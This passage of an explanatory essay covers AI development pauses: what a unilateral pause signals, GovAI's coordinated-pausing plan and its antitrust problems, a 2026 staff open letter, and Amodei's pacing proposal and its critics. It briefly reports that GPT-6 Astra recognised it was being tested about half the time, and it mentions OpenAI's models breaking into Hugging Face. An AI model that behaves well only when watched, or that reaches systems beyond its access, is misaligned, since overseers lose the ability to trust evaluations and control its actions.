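Which of them is right depends on how often people think the company would pause without good cause. Suppose officials see a 20 percent chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous, and expect it to pause in 60 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent of cases where it isn't. If the company pauses, they should raise their estimate of the danger to 60 percent. But if they expect it to pause in 40 percent of the harmless cases, because it is behind schedule or wants publicity, they should raise their estimate only to about 27 percent.

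A company that cautiously promises to pause whenever it can't show a model is safe will therefore pause for more models that are actually harmless, so the public learns less from each pause. A company that wanted its pause to be a warning would have to publish the evidence behind it, ideally with outside confirmation. Anthropic's six-week delay was a poor test of this idea because the company said no incident had prompted it.

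Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be the best way to sound the alarm in some future circumstances, depending on the evidence and the politics, but he has little confidence that anyone could specify those circumstances in advance. He also compares the race to a game that might end in a draw, where the most credible person to propose a draw is the one who is winning. A developer that pauses long enough to fall behind may look as though it wants to slow the others down because it can't beat them.

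Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A country that can resume risks less than a company that stops indefinitely, but no single developer can pause on behalf of the whole country.

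The false-alarm argument has weakened somewhat since Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the panel discusses why the break-in got the public's attention when years of talk about extinction had not. The writer Jasmine Sun thinks it connected with existing anger about data centres. When OpenAI paused some training that August, it could point to an accident that people had already heard about.

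Companies that wait for clear evidence also risk their tests becoming less informative. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested. If a model behaves well in a test it recognises, researchers can't be sure how it will behave elsewhere. Its developer may then get no convincing evidence of danger until something goes wrong outside the laboratory.

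### Pausing together

The most detailed plan for a joint halt came from GovAI in September 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, other developers with similar models should also pause training and deployment, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing research that could help others build such models. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

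Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of their models failed its tests. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

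A joint pause would weaken one incentive to understate risk, because reporting a failed test would stop a company's closest competitors too. But a company with a weaker model might not have to stop, and would then use the time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett don't specify which models count as "similar" or how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, the two points companies would dispute most.

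The scheme also has a legal problem, which Alaga and Schuett acknowledge. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A federal law on joint research offers companies only partial protection.

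Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price before a client chose one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where public safety was at stake. AI developers could argue that their case is different because they would be agreeing on safety conditions, not prices, but they could not be sure of winning.

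Alaga and Schuett suggest that a shared auditor could avoid some of these antitrust concerns by notifying each developer of a failed test, so that competitors didn't have to contact each other. That makes them less likely to discuss prices or products, but courts can still find a conspiracy among competitors who coordinate through a middleman. Companies have more freedom to ask for a law together, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even by competitors who would benefit. A pause that the government ordered would not depend on an agreement between the companies.

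### The staff letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading American developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this automation.

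The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this was a large part of the letter's success, since people could sign without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, who work on policy at a research group called the Institute for Progress, report that it later had more than 1,300 signatures. They find three claims implied in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the ability to slow down would be a good response. They are not sure of the first two, but recommend preparing anyway, with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

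The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the objections that followed. The sharpest was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. But in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a company can consistently want everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone. The objection applies with more force to smaller steps, such as admitting inspectors or publishing safety tests, which a company can take without its rivals' agreement.

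### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that an agreement be sought with China. He said he did not want to halt training. Under his proposal, companies might have to show that a model met an alignment standard before making it more capable, or accept limits on computing power, kinds of training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

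He also asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss such limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported versions of the idea within hours. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wanted any agreement with China to have either "ironclad verifiability" or a scope narrow enough that cheating would not threaten the other side's military survival.

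Neither government welcomed this. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. The accusation had some basis, because he also wanted tighter controls on the chips that China could buy. Slowing down and widening America's lead can be compatible aims, since a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, though The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking for both. Still, China has little reason to join a slowdown meant to keep it behind, just as Chaser has little reason to pause in second place.

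Checking compliance would be difficult too. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Later agreements limited missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers when seen from outside. In *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can even measure where the frontier is.

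A simpler rule might be easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a temporary government ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Companies might, for instance, have to use all their computing power to run existing models. Inspectors would then need to know what the computers were doing, but would not have to decide whether a new model was too capable. But such a rule would also stop the training runs that safety researchers want to study.

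Some critics think pacing would mainly protect the companies already in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could meet the new requirements. This is a fair objection to expensive paperwork that applies to everyone, but it is less convincing against a limit on the most capable models, which would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI first and give smaller companies time to catch up. Who benefited would depend on the details, which companies such as Anthropic will try to influence.

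Rival executives could support the proposal without giving anything up, because none of them had agreed to a specific limit. Hassabis said that it pointed in the right direction, but Google released its Gemini 4 models that autumn. Freedom Bunker reports that Google claims first place for the last of them in a ranking of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that had prompted Amodei's warning. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

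Google's releases gave Anthropic a practical reason not to wait long by itself, though Google broke no promise and Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models. Amodei thinks regulation would be the most effective way to pace the industry, because it would also cover companies that don't want to cooperate. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers depend on following American ones, the United States could delay its own companies by some months and keep most of its lead. A delay of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary, would require an agreement with China.
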